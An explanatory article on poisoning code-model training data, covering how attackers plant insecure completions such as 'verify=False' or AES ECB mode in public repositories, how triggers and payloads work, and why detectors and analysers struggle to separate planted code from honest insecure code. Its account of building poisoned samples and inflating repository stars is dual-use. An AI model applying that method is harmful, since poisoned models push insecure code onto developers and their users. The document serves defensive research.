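# Insecure code in legitimate repositories and why it hides poisoned training data

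## Code models, poisoned training data and two insecure lines of code

A code model is a language model trained on source code to complete or write programs. Developers use code models in their editors to finish a line or a function, and as agents that change whole projects. The models learn largely from public repositories, the online project folders where programmers publish their work. Almost anyone can publish a repository, and data poisoning exploits this. An attacker publishes files designed to change what a model suggests after training on them, for instance so that it proposes insecure code.

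Poisoned training data is hard to filter out by searching for insecure code, because honest programmers also write code that looks insecure, and in some programs it does no harm. Two short pieces of Python show the difficulty. One switches off a security check, and the other selects a weak form of encryption.

### How a code model learns

A code model is trained on files cut into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, a bracket or part of a name. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) give an example in *You Autocomplete Me*, from a small model they trained on 2,800 popular Python repositories. A developer has begun typing a call that sets up encryption and must now choose a mode. Among the encryption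 module's options, the model gave a probability of 91.7 per cent to CBC and 3.8 per cent to ECB, which is insecure for most purposes. Training rewards likely code, so it favours secure code only in so far as programmers usually write the secure version in that situation.

Current models also learn to fill gaps. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the software company JetBrains built for its editors. The team cut files at two random points and trained the model to produce the middle from the text on either side. Code both above and below the cursor can therefore influence a suggestion.

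Kojic and colleagues collected permissively licensed raw code from public repositories, removed duplicate files and trained on the rest three times. That came to roughly 958 billion of about 10.6 trillion training tokens. Selecting files by licence does not screen out insecure code, and removing duplicate files does not remove a line that recurs in many different files. A planted file that passes both steps enters training three times. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, likewise took source code in 370 programming languages from GitHub, the largest host of public repositories. For about 600 billion tokens of it, the team kept each project's files together so that the model could learn how they depend on one another. The team later filtered for security when it chose example answers to coding questions, but that filter did not change the repository files.

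### Poisoned samples, triggers and payloads

A poisoned sample is a training file that an attacker wrote or altered to change what the model later suggests. The attacker needs no access to the company that trains the model. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) bases its threat model on the observation that there are "minimal barriers" to altering or publishing a public repository.

Publishing a file does not guarantee that a model builder will download it. Builders have often picked repositories by their stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Schuster and colleagues found that 600 stars could put a project among the top 5,000 Python repositories in a GitHub archive from 2020, and that online services offered stars for sale. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, still assume that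 an attacker publishes code and then inflates its popularity. The assumption is reasonable, but the experiments by Schuster and colleagues did not test it, because they put the poisoned files into the training set themselves.

The payload is the insecure completion that the attacker wants the model to suggest (some papers call it the bait). The trigger is the surrounding code or text in which the attacker wants the payload to appear. Suppose a programmer has typed this much:

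```python
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.
```

The choice of an encryption mode is the trigger, and `MODE_ECB` is the payload. In the first poisoning experiment on code completion, Schuster and colleagues made poisoned samples for this pair by searching real repositories for lines that choose a mode, changing the choice to ECB and inserting the altered lines into otherwise ordinary files. The files had to be syntactically valid Python, but they did not have to work, because nobody runs a training file. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes a closely related method for web applications, in which the attacker takes a file that builds a page with a safe function and swaps in an unsafe one, so that the poisoned sample differs from the original in a single expression.

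An attacker who works only through training data cannot edit the code that a victim later types. The trigger therefore has to be something that victims will write anyway, and a common coding task works well. Some researchers, including Yan and colleagues, use "trigger" more narrowly. They call an attack a backdoor attack when the attacker adds an explicit trigger to the prompt, and a poisoning attack when the insecure code is meant to appear in any relevant context. In the broader sense, the coding task is itself the trigger in a poisoning attack. To test whether either kind of attack worked, researchers compare the poisoned model with a clean model, which is trained without poisoned samples.

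### `requests.get(url, verify=False)`

Requests is a Python library for fetching web pages and other data. When a program uses it to contact a server over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, the server presents a certificate, a small file that ties the server's name to a cryptographic key. Certificate verification confirms that the program has reached the intended server. The program checks that the certificate has a signature that leads back to an authority it trusts, that the name on the certificate matches the name it requested, and that the certificate has not expired. If any of these checks fails, Requests stops with an error.

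Requests' *Advanced Usage* explains that with `verify=False`, a program will accept any certificate, even one with the wrong name or an expired date, which leaves it open to a man-in-the-middle attack. For example, an attacker who controls a hotel's wireless router can redirect the program's request for a payment company's server to the attacker's own machine. That machine presents a certificate that the attacker made. Verification would end the connection there, but without it the program sets up an encrypted connection to the attacker's machine, which opens a second, proper connection to the payment company and passes messages back and forth.

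The connection appears to work normally at both ends, but the program is encrypting its data for an attacker who sits between them. The attacker can read passwords and access keys, and can change an amount or an account number in transit. Someone who only listens to the traffic gains much less, because it is still encrypted.

Researchers have already used this setting as a payload in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), where it appears in a request to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The poisoned model's rate of insecure code rose to 53 per cent on questions that offered a secure and an insecure answer. The poison entered through users' feedback on a model's answers rather than through repositories, but the payload would be the same in either case.

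### `AES.MODE_ECB`

AES is a standard block cipher. Under a secret key it turns exactly 16 bytes of text (128 bits) into 16 bytes of ciphertext. A longer message needs a mode of operation, which is a rule for applying the cipher repeatedly. ECB, short for Electronic Codebook, is the simplest such rule: cut the message into blocks and encrypt each one separately. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the blocks of the message and E is the cipher under a fixed key, then

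Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ).

Two ciphertext blocks are equal exactly when the original blocks of text are equal. The cipher always turns the same block into the same ciphertext, and if two different blocks produced the same ciphertext, nobody could decrypt it.

In this example, a message records four votes, each padded with spaces to fill one 16-byte block. The letters in the table stand for blocks of ciphertext that look random.

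| Block | Text | Ciphertext in ECB mode | Ciphertext in CBC mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `vote: YES` | K | R |
| 2 | `vote: NO` | M | S |
| 3 | `vote: YES` | K | T |
| 4 | `vote: YES` | K | U |

An observer without the key cannot decrypt K or M. The pattern K, M, K, K nevertheless gives away that the first, third and fourth voters agreed and that the second did not. If the observer happens to be the first voter, she now knows how everyone voted. CBC, or Cipher Block Chaining, avoids this by mixing each block with the previous ciphertext block before encryption:

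Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁),

where ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit and C₀ is an unpredictable starting value. Equal votes then almost certainly give different ciphertext.

Mouha and Dworkin (2023) point out another weakness of ECB in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST. Unless the program separately protects against tampering, an attacker can replace one ciphertext block with another without affecting the neighbouring blocks. Copying K over M changes the second voter's NO to YES, and the attacker doesn't need the key to do it.

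Developers may use ECB because it needs no starting value, which makes it the easiest mode to implement. Mouha and Dworkin suggest that developers may also not fully understand the risk. They list the video-call program Zoom, the automation server Jenkins and the cryptographic library Bouncy Castle among the products with recorded vulnerabilities from ECB, and none of that code came from an attacker. They also allow that ECB may suit some specific uses.

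### The same line in two programs

Here is the certificate setting in a test that a developer runs against a server on her own machine:

```python
def test_status_page():
    url = "https://localhost:8443/status"
    r = requests.get(url, verify=False)
    assert r.status_code == 200
```

And here it is in a program that looks up payments:

```python
def fetch_payment(payment_id):
    url = f"https://pay.example.com/{payment_id}?key={API_KEY}"
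    r = requests.get(url, verify=False)
    return r.json()
```

The third line of each function is identical. In the test, the request never leaves the computer, and the developer probably made the certificate herself, so verification would fail even without an attack. In the payment client, the request carries a secret key across the internet, and with verification off, the hotel router could intercept it.

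Official advice on the line is not consistent either. Requests' developers still write in the manual for the May 2026 release that the setting "may be useful during local development or testing". GitHub recommends never using it when making a request, in *Request without certificate validation*, a rule for its code-checking tool CodeQL.

Identifying which of the two programs is dangerous would not establish who wrote it or why. A programmer could have turned off verification in the payment client to get past an error message and then forgotten about it. An attacker could also have published the same file as a poisoned sample. Insecure code written without malice is not unusual. A reviewer pointed out to Schuster and colleagues that two of the three projects they had chosen as example victims already misused cryptography before any attack.

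When a planted line of code is identical to one written in good faith, any evidence that distinguishes them has to come from outside the line. That evidence could include the surrounding code, the account that published it, the number of similar files in the collection, or the behaviour of a model trained on those files.

### Measuring a detector

Static analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep search source code for known patterns without running it. They are good at finding a payload that the attacker has written out plainly. When Aghakhani and colleagues ran an existing Semgrep rule on web-application files poisoned this way, it flagged every one. That result does not show how many honest files the rule would also flag, and a useful detector has to flag few of those.

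Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model builder has 100,000 ordinary files that use Requests, and 2,000 of them contain `verify=False`. An attacker adds 100 poisoned files with the same setting as the payload. The builder runs an analyser that flags every file where it finds the setting, but in 10 of the poisoned files the attacker has written it in a form that the analyser's pattern does not match.

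| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned files | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary files | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| All files | 2,090 | 98,010 | 100,100 |

*Recall* is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless samples that it flags, here 2,000 out of 100,000, or 2 per cent. "Harmless" means only that no attacker planted the sample. *Precision* is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, here 90 out of 2,090, or about 4.3 per cent. Precision depends on what the detector is supposed to find. GitHub rates the precision of its own `verify=False` rule as medium, but that rating concerns how often the rule finds a real weakness, whether or not an attacker planted it.

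The *base rate* is how common something is before anyone applies a test. Here it is the share of ordinary code that contains the insecure pattern, which is 2 per cent. It equals the false positive rate in this example because an analyser that flags the pattern and nothing else will flag every ordinary file that has it. If only 10 of the 100,000 ordinary files had contained `verify=False`, the same analyser, with the same recall and the same poisoned files, would have flagged 100 files, 90 of them poisoned, and its precision would have been 90 per cent.

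How much this matters depends on what the builder does with the flagged files. Deleting them all would remove 2 per cent of the ordinary files, which a builder with plenty of data might accept, but would leave in the 10 poisoned files the analyser missed. An investigator trying to identify the attacker has a harder job. They would have to read about 23 files for each poisoned one, and if the texts really are identical, the flagged line would offer no clues.

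## What makes a piece of code insecure

A test against a local server and a payment client can both call `requests.get(url, verify=False)`, but only the payment client gives an attacker anything to steal. Whether code is insecure depends on both the code, c, and its setting, e, which covers what the program protects, who might attack it and where it runs. S(c, e) is 1 if someone in setting e could use c's behaviour to read, change or disrupt something the program has to protect, and 0 otherwise.

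In general, nobody can compute S from the code alone. Let c be the request with verification off, e₁ the local test and e₂ the payment client. Then S(c, e₁) = 0 and S(c, e₂) = 1. A detector that receives only c must return the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Better engineering would not help, because the missing information is not in the input. The most that such a detector could produce is a probability:

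P(S = 1 | c) = Σₑ P(e | c) · S(c, e).

This is the share of c's occurrences that are harmful. Suppose 30 of every 100 copies of the line are in programs like the payment client. The right answer is then 30 per cent for every copy, including the 70 harmless ones.

A detector can do better when it sees more code. In the local test, the address `https://localhost:8443/status` is one line above the request, so the whole function shows most of the context. A whole repository shows more, but some of the context isn't in any file. The payment client's source does not show whether its access key still opens a real account or whether anyone runs the program.

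### Patterns, misuses, vulnerabilities and ignored warnings

Researchers use several terms for suspicious code, and only some depend on the setting. An insecure pattern is text, such as `verify=False` or `MODE_ECB`, that a static analyser can search for. An exploitable vulnerability is code for which S(c, e) = 1 in the setting where it runs.

Cryptographic misuse lies between the two. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to any use of a cryptographic programming interface that experts consider insecure, even if the program runs without an error. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2023) defines misuse as a departure from an interface's specification, which can restrict the context of a call as well as its inputs and outputs. So a specification could in principle allow a weak setting for one purpose and forbid it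 for another. A tool that checks for misuse usually has no record of the purpose, so it has to treat the weak setting as misuse in both cases.

An effective false positive is a warning that is correct under the rule but that the developer will not act on. In an ordinary false positive, the tool is wrong. Wickert and colleagues found an ordinary one in CogniCrypt, the analyser they used on open-source Java programs. Someone had misspelt the name of a secure padding scheme in its rules, so it reported programs that used the scheme correctly.

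| Term | What decides whether it applies | Local test | Payment client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure pattern | The text of the code | Yes | Yes |
| Cryptographic misuse | The experts' rule | Yes, under a strict rule | Yes |
| Exploitable vulnerability | The setting | No | Yes |
| Effective false positive | The developer's response to the warning | Probably | Only if the developer dismisses it |

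An effective false positive can still be harmful, as the last row shows. If a developer wrongly dismisses a warning about the payment client, the warning counts as an effective false positive, but the hotel router can still read the key. A milder case is a warning about Java passwords stored as text strings, which stay in memory until the system clears them. Programs should keep passwords in byte arrays, which they can erase, but some interfaces provide passwords only as strings. Wickert and colleagues class such warnings as potential effective false positives because the developer has no easy way to comply, although the code still carries a small risk.

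### How often the answer lies outside the function

The argument about S shows that some code cannot be judged alone. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, studied how often this is true of single functions. They drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three collections that researchers use to train and test vulnerability detectors. If a security fix changed a function, the collection labelled the old version vulnerable. Over more than 150 hours, two security researchers independently examined each function and its fix, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

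Only 151 of the 300 functions had caused a vulnerability. Programmers had changed many of the others to accommodate the fix elsewhere or to tidy the layout in the same commit. For all 151, the reviewers needed information from outside the function to establish that it was vulnerable.

One example is a function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite that divides an array into `num_splits` equal parts. If another part of the program passes it a zero, it divides by zero and crashes. That can't happen if every caller checks the number first, but a reader can't tell from the function alone whether they do. Security depended on the function's arguments in this way in 40 to 47 per cent of the cases, varying by collection. In another 43 to 52 per cent, it depended on another function that the code called. The rest depended on type declarations, global variables and macros, or the machine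 running the program.

Risse and colleagues then tried the reverse with 90 functions labelled secure. For each one, they attempted to invent a reasonable program in which the function would cause a vulnerability, and they succeeded for 82. The text of those 82 functions therefore cannot guarantee their safety, although the functions may not endanger anyone, since the invented programs may not exist.

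The collections consist mainly of C code, and many of the faults were memory errors, such as writing past the end of an array. For these errors, whether a dangerous value can arrive depends on the outside code. With `verify=False`, the weakness is already visible, and the outside code determines whether anything depends on it. The study therefore supports the general claim about context, but its result of 151 out of 151 should not be taken as an estimate for Python security settings.

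Detectors had nevertheless scored well on these collections. To find out why, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how many times each word occurred in a function. On the BigVul collection, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, was 0.86, against 0.96 for the best published detector they had found. On DiverseVul, the same method scored only 0.11, against 0.48. A high score on some benchmarks is therefore possible without any information about how the code works or where it runs, though this does not prove that the published detectors rely on word counts.

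### Acceptable uses and how they go wrong

One can often state the condition under which an insecure pattern does no harm, but that condition can stop holding even if the code doesn't change.

| Code | Acceptable if | Dangerous once |
|---|---|---|
| Verification off for a local server with a self-signed certificate | Traffic stays on the developer's machine | Someone points the program at a remote server |
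| Verification off in a prototype | Only its developers run it, with invented data | The prototype ships |
| ECB on a single block, or inside another mode | The input is random or never repeats | Inputs repeat, or a message runs to several blocks |
| Obsolete encryption for an old device | The device supports nothing better and the network is isolated | The setting spreads to other connections |
| MD5 as a file checksum | Only accidental changes matter | An attacker can prepare the files |
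| A fixed key in a test | The key protects nothing outside the test | Real data depends on the same key |
| A deliberately vulnerable teaching program | It runs in an isolated lab | Someone puts it online or copies from it |

#### Test servers and prototypes

A self-signed certificate is signed by its owner instead of a certificate authority. Anyone can make one for free, so developers often use them on test servers, but a client will reject the certificate unless it has another reason to trust it. When the server runs on the developer's own machine, an attacker would already need access to that machine to intercept the request, and could probably do more harm with that access.

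But test programs often read the server's address from a configuration file, so the same test may connect to `localhost` on one run and use a real password to connect to a remote shared server on another.

In *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013) found 82 Android and iPhone apps with faulty certificate checks and contacted the 78 developers responsible. Fourteen agreed to an interview. Five of them had disabled verification because their test servers used self-signed certificates, and had then forgotten to remove the code before release.

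Three of these five recognised the danger when Fahl and colleagues described it. The other two did not, and referred to a test with Wireshark, a program that records network traffic, in which the app's data had been unreadable: "I really cannot see what the problem is here." That test shows that someone who only listens to the traffic can't read the data, but it doesn't rule out a man-in-the-middle attack.

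Other developers had different reasons. One wanted to avoid paying for a certificate, some were meeting customers' requests, and one had trusted a popular networking library that left verification off by default. Another defended the setting by saying that the connection sent only the phone's model and its IMEI, a number that identifies the handset. Both sides knew what the code did but disagreed about whether the data needed protection, so their disagreement was about e rather than c.

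The interviews show how test code gets into products but not how often, because the sample included only developers who had shipped a faulty app and left out those who had remembered to restore verification. Three months after warning all 78 developers, Fahl and colleagues found that 51 had not fixed the problem.

#### ECB on one block

ECB reveals only which blocks are equal, so it reveals nothing when no block repeats. For example, in a challenge-response protocol, a door checks an identity card by sending it a random 16-byte number, called a challenge. The card encrypts the challenge under a secret key and returns the result, and the door performs the same encryption and compares. Each challenge fills one block and is new, so an eavesdropper who records one exchange cannot answer the next. If the door repeated a challenge, a recorded answer would open it. If a programmer reused the card's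 encryption function for the four votes, the pattern K, M, K, K would reappear.

ECB also turns up inside secure modes. Mouha and Dworkin observe in their report that using a block cipher directly is the same as using ECB on exactly one block. Counter mode, or CTR, does this repeatedly. It encrypts a series of counter values T₁, T₂ and so on, and combines each result with a block of the message:

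Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E(Tᵢ).

A programmer who writes CTR by hand in Python may well get E from `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)`. An analyser that searches for `MODE_ECB` will flag the line, even though equal message blocks now produce different ciphertext. The code keeps the message confidential as long as no counter value repeats under the same key. If Tᵢ = Tⱼ, the two encrypted counters cancel out and Cᵢ ⊕ Cⱼ = Pᵢ ⊕ Pⱼ, so an observer who knows either block can work out the other. The fault would then be in the code that manages the counter, which may be in a different file.

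Official US guidance on ECB is also moving towards rules that depend on what it is used for. In April 2023, NIST (2023) decided to limit its approval of ECB to uses that its other guidance specifically allows, such as a challenge-response protocol. The NIST draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) would disallow ECB for encrypting secret data. It would still permit programs to decrypt data already encrypted with ECB, and would keep ECB acceptable for challenge-response protocols and for generating the starting values that other modes need.

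That draft was still not final in April 2026, when the publication record for Barker and Roginsky listed only the October 2024 version. NIST's *Block Cipher Techniques* (2017), a list of approved modes that the agency updated in November 2025, still includes ECB for confidentiality. NIST has said it plans to retire ECB for secret data, but the published records do not show that this rule has taken effect.

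The developers of the programming language Go acted on the draft early and had to decide how software should apply the distinction. Their change to the language's AES code, *crypto/internal/fips140/aes*, marks a direct call to the block cipher as not approved, but does not mark the same operation when one of Go's own higher-level modes performs it. They could separate these cases because they had written the higher-level modes. A programmer's handwritten CTR gets the same mark as a careless use of ECB because both call the block cipher directly.

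#### Old devices and old data

Sometimes only a weak algorithm will work. For example, a program must use ECB to decrypt an archive that was encrypted with ECB ten years ago. Barker and Roginsky call this legacy use, and advise that applications should by default treat the decrypted data as no better protected than unencrypted data. They call algorithms deprecated if they carry some risk but are still permitted. The data's owner must examine the risk and decide whether to use a deprecated algorithm, so whether using one is acceptable depends, by design, on the setting.

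Old protocols raise the same difficulty. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 of TLS, the protocol that protects HTTPS traffic, are obsolete. NIST (2026) announced in November that its revised guidelines will not generally allow support for them. After a date still to be set, makers of cryptographic modules will need an "exceptional justification" to include these versions for servers outside government.

A program might have a good reason to use TLS 1.0 if it connects to a factory controller that supports only that version, sits on an isolated network and can't be updated. The usual mistake would be to enable TLS 1.0 for the whole program rather than for that one connection. The program's connection to the payroll server could then fall back to TLS 1.0 too. Replacing the controller would not fix this unless someone also changed the code.

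#### Checksums, test keys and teaching programs

MD5 is a hash function that turns a file of any length into a 16-byte digest. If the file changes, the digest almost certainly changes too. Cryptographers have broken MD5, which means an attacker can construct two different files with the same digest. Wickert and colleagues nevertheless found uses that are harmless because they aren't meant to stop an attacker. The monitoring tool UAVStack uses MD5 to detect when a file has changed, and the machine-learning library deeplearning4j uses it to check that a calculation has not changed its input.

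The same MD5 checksum would be dangerous in a system where a reviewer approves a file by its digest. An attacker could create a harmless file and a malicious one with the same digest, submit the harmless one for review and swap them afterwards. The attacker would have to make both files, because nobody has a practical method for matching the MD5 digest of a file that someone else wrote. The danger therefore also depends on who supplied the original file.

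Wickert and colleagues rank a fixed encryption key among the most serious misuses. That ranking is right for a product, because anyone who reads the program can decrypt the data. But tests of encryption software need fixed keys. A common test encrypts a known message under a known key and compares the result with a published answer, which would be impossible with a random key. A fixed key in a test becomes a problem when a developer pastes in a working key because the test server requires one, or writes a program that falls back on the test key when its configuration is missing.

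Some code has to be insecure to do its job. Programs for teaching security contain faults for students to find. Wickert and colleagues also found deliberate misuses in the tests of a static analyser from SonarSource. Those tests confirm that the analyser catches insecure code, so repairing the examples would break the tests.

S describes only what happens when c runs in e. A code model that learns a harmless line from an analyser's test or a local server script may later suggest it in a payment client, where it does harm. A safe file written in good faith can therefore push a model towards insecure suggestions, just as a poisoned sample can.

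### The case for a stricter rule

A stricter view is that programmers should avoid insecure patterns even where they do no harm, because a safer way nearly always exists and test code leaks into products. For the local server, the developer can create a private certificate authority, use it to sign the server's certificate, and tell Requests to trust that authority:

```python
r = requests.get(url, verify="tests/test-ca.pem")
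```

Fahl and colleagues report a similar earlier recommendation for apps, which was to put the test authority's public key in a temporary store of trusted certificates. This helps most when someone forgets to change the line. A payment client that trusts only the test authority will refuse to connect to the real payment server, and the developer will find out the first time they try it. With `verify=False`, the forgotten setting causes no error to alert the developer. The safer way is even easier for checksums, since replacing MD5 with SHA-256 usually takes a single edit.

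One good reply to this demand is that no safer mode will decrypt an old ECB archive, and another is that an analyser cannot be tested without bad examples. Maintainers also sometimes reject the demand outright. When Wickert and colleagues reported misuses, one maintainer answered that "the usage is secure in our setting", and another that the company did not ship the affected component to customers. Such answers can be mistaken, as the Wireshark test was, but they are the right kind of answer because they concern the facts on which S depends.

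The strict view is persuasive as advice about how to write code. For certificate verification, the extra work is small and the possible loss is large. But this advice does not change what existing code does. The local test is harmless even if its author should have set up a private certificate authority, and public repositories contain code as programmers wrote it, whether or not it follows the advice.

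Fahl and colleagues doubted that advice would be enough. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, they found that people replying to questions about certificate errors mainly explained how to turn the checks off, without mentioning the danger. Those discussions had more than 30,000 views. They proposed moving the decision from the app's code to the phone's settings. Developers could switch off verification for a chosen app on their own phones, while the same app on a customer's phone would always verify certificates. If a developer forgot to turn verification back on, only that developer would be affected.

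### Marking the setting in the code

Programmers can also record the setting next to the code, and several languages and tools provide a way to do it. Python has one for weak hash functions:

```python
digest = hashlib.md5(data, usedforsecurity=False)
```

The extra argument does not change the digest. It marks the hash as not used for security, which lets the call run on systems whose administrators have blocked MD5 for security purposes. Bandit, a static analyser for Python, does not report calls marked this way.

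Comments can have a similar effect:

```python
r = requests.get(url, verify=False)  # nosec B501
```

The comment `nosec B501` makes Bandit skip its check for disabled certificate verification on that line. The developer doesn't have to give a reason. If a colleague copies the line, comment included, from a test into a payment client, Bandit won't flag it there either.

The most common mark is probably the file's location. Developers usually keep tests in a directory called `tests` or start their file names with `test_`, and many teams set their analysers to skip them. But the SonarSource tests that Wickert and colleagues examined did not follow the typical naming scheme, so a filter based on it would have treated the deliberate misuses in them as product code.

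Android's network settings go further than a declaration. An app's developer can list additional certificate authorities that the app will trust only in its debugging version:

```xml
<debug-overrides>
  <trust-anchors>
    <certificates src="@raw/test_ca" />
  </trust-anchors>
</debug-overrides>
```

Certificate verification stays on, and the test server passes because the app trusts the authority that signed the server's certificate. Android ignores this block unless the app is marked as debuggable, and Google's app store does not accept debuggable apps. This achieves much of what Fahl and colleagues wanted, because a developer who forgets to remove the block does not expose customers to it.

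Nothing similar enforces Python's argument, the Bandit comment or the directory name. They record what the author believed about the setting, or wanted others to believe, and an attacker can add them to a poisoned sample as easily as an honest programmer can add them to a test.

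## How often flagged code turns out to be harmless

Several research teams have checked whether code flagged by an analyser was actually harmful. In effect, they were estimating how often S = 0 for code that breaks a rule. A model builder needs that figure to judge how much harmless code they would lose by deleting everything an analyser flags. The chance that a flagged file is free of poison is higher than this figure, because honest programmers write harmful code too.

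### What researchers found when they read the code

Wickert and colleagues started with 936 open-source Java projects, 210 of which used cryptography. CogniCrypt reported at least one misuse in 88.10 per cent of those 210, and 2,695 misuses in total. The team then examined a random sample of 157 misuses by hand.

They could not reach a verdict on 31 of the 157, a fifth of the sample, even though they could read each project's source code. For the other 126, the paper lists 93 correct warnings and 35 false positives, which add up to 128. The categories within the 93 add up correctly, so there were probably 33 false positives. On either count, CogniCrypt was wrong by its own standard in slightly more than a quarter of the cases they could judge.

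Nine of the 126 warnings, or 7 per cent, concerned code with no security purpose. The share was much higher for `MessageDigest`, the Java class that computes hashes such as MD5, at 22.86 per cent, which fits 8 findings out of 35. With a sample that small, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 39 per cent.

Thirteen more warnings pointed to the deliberate misuses in SonarSource's analyser tests. If the two groups do not overlap, 22 findings were harmless, or 17 per cent of the 126 and 24 per cent of the 93 correct warnings. But all 13 came from one analyser's tests, and a sample from other projects might well have contained no such warnings.

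Wickert and colleagues also rated 42.78 per cent of the misuses (1,153 of 2,695) as high severity. They had examined only 157 misuses by hand, so the rating must reflect the kind of misuse rather than what each program protects. Even a fixed key in a test would count as severe, which means that subtracting 42.78 from 100 doesn't give the share that is harmless. The rating does show that a large share of the misuses would matter in a product.

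Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2020), in *Java Cryptography Uses in the Wild*, ran CogniCrypt on 489 Java projects that used cryptography and found misuse in 487 of them. They did not select for popularity, and half the projects had five stars or fewer. Breaking one rule was enough for a project to be counted, and some of the rules are strict. For example, 160 of the warnings were for passing values of a forbidden type to `KeyStore`, a class that loads stored keys. A typical case is a password held as a text string.

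Two members of the team checked 1,280 of the records by hand and rejected 74 (6 per cent) as mistakes by the analyser. They judged mainly by CogniCrypt's own rules, so their check is good evidence that the analyser applied those rules reliably, but it does not show whether the code was dangerous.

### What maintainers answered

Both teams also wrote to the people who maintain the code, as did Zhang, Kabir and colleagues in *Automatic Detection of Java Cryptographic API Misuses*. They ran several analysers on 200 projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large open-source organisation, and removed the false alarms by hand, so they reported only real violations of the rules.

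| | Wickert and colleagues | Hazhirpasand and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports sent | 55 | 216 | 57 |
| Replies | 22 | 140 | 47 |
| Replies that dismissed the finding because of its setting | 15 | 46 | 26 |
| Dismissals as a share of replies | 68% | 33% | 55% |
| Dismissals as a share of all reports | 27% | 21% | 46% |
| Maintainers who fixed the code or agreed to | 1 | 7 | 9 |

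The 15 dismissals in the first column are replies that amounted to calling the finding an effective false positive. Maintainers rejected four more reports, shown in the third column, because they wanted to see a working attack first.

These shares are hard to interpret because some maintainers did not reply, and those who disagree with a report may be more likely to answer it. If every maintainer who did not reply would have accepted the report, dismissals would make up 21 to 46 per cent of the total, as in the table. If they would all have dismissed it, the range would be 56 to 87 per cent. The samples also differ. Zhang and colleagues selected at most seven findings for each of 12 Java classes, so rare kinds of misuse count for as much as common ones.

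Many of the dismissals are convincing. Maintainers told Hazhirpasand and colleagues that they used MD5, a broken hash function, to turn an email address into the web address of a user's picture, or to notice that a template had changed. One used SHA-1, which is also broken, because the WebSocket standard requires it in the opening exchange. One of the Apache projects used an ordinary random-number generator to pick which server to contact next. Analysers flag such generators because an attacker can predict their output, but an attacker would gain nothing by predicting it here.

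Ten of the 26 dismissals that Zhang and colleagues received concerned outdated code or tests that would never reach users. The other 16 concerned code that the maintainers did not consider security-sensitive, and 11 of those were about hashes or random numbers.

#### Why findings stay unfixed

Some maintainers left code alone for reasons that have nothing to do with its being harmless. In the survey by Hazhirpasand and colleagues, 15 repositories no longer had active maintenance, and in five cases the developers referred the team to the library that contained the fault. Developers of 32 repositories asked for an explanation. Another 17 invited the researchers to submit a correction themselves, including one who wrote: "I'm not sure if I understand the problem. I am not a cryptologist." (The printed categories account for 135 of the 140 replies.)

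Maintainers of the Apache projects responded positively to 17 reports but fixed only nine. Incomplete advice was one difficulty. For instance, the analysers recommended replacing ECB with CBC, but changing only the name of the mode can make the program fail, because CBC needs a starting value that the old code does not supply. Re-enabling certificate verification could require obtaining certificate files and configuring the program to use them. Public repositories therefore contain insecure code that their maintainers would like to replace.

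#### When a dismissal is wrong

A maintainer usually knows what the code is for but may not know how an attack works. One maintainer told Hazhirpasand and colleagues that the project had to use SHA-1 because MySQL's authentication plugins did not support SHA-256, but MySQL's documentation described a plugin that did, available since version 5.6. Another defended MD5 by pointing out that Java still supported it, which is irrelevant to whether MD5 is safe.

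None of the three teams tested the dismissals by attacking the programs, so their figures measure how often maintainers believe a finding is harmless, and some of those beliefs are mistaken. A maintainer's acceptance of a finding is also weak evidence that the code is vulnerable, because the maintainer may invite a correction without understanding the problem.

### ECB, weak hashes and unencrypted connections

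The share of flagged code that turns out to be harmless varies with the pattern. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the most detail on this in *Towards Precise Reporting of Cryptographic Misuses*. They ran two analysers on 3,489 open-source Android apps and a third on 1,177 firmware images (the software of devices such as routers), then traced why individual warnings were unhelpful. Their term "ineffectual true positive" means much the same as "effective false positive".

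Chen and colleagues concentrated on warnings that were frequent or looked likely to be false. That was a sensible way to find harmless uses, but the sample is not representative, and they put little weight on overall percentages.

They examined 57 warnings from the analyser CryptoGuard about AES in ECB mode without padding, and judged 22 (39 per cent) to be ineffectual. In all 22, the programmer was using ECB on single blocks to build something else, such as a handwritten counter mode. Seventeen were in Bitcoin wallets that implemented a standard for encrypting private keys, and the other five were in code for two secure modes, EAX and OCB. In the firmware, 140 of 566 ECB warnings (25 per cent) had a similar explanation.

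Apps often include the same libraries, so one harmless piece of code can produce a warning in each app that contains it. The 22 cases are therefore not 22 independent programming decisions. The 39 per cent figure would probably be lower in a collection with fewer Bitcoin wallets.

A warning can be ineffectual without the flagged code being harmless. NTLM, an old login protocol for Microsoft networks, requires the obsolete cipher DES in ECB mode. It accounted for 233 of CryptoGuard's 716 warnings about ECB and outdated ciphers, or 32.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues class these warnings as ineffectual because an app's developer can't change the protocol without losing the ability to log in. But they also describe NTLM's algorithms as weak, and whether anyone can exploit them depends on the connection. Counting all 233 as harmless would therefore overstate the share of flagged code that is harmless.

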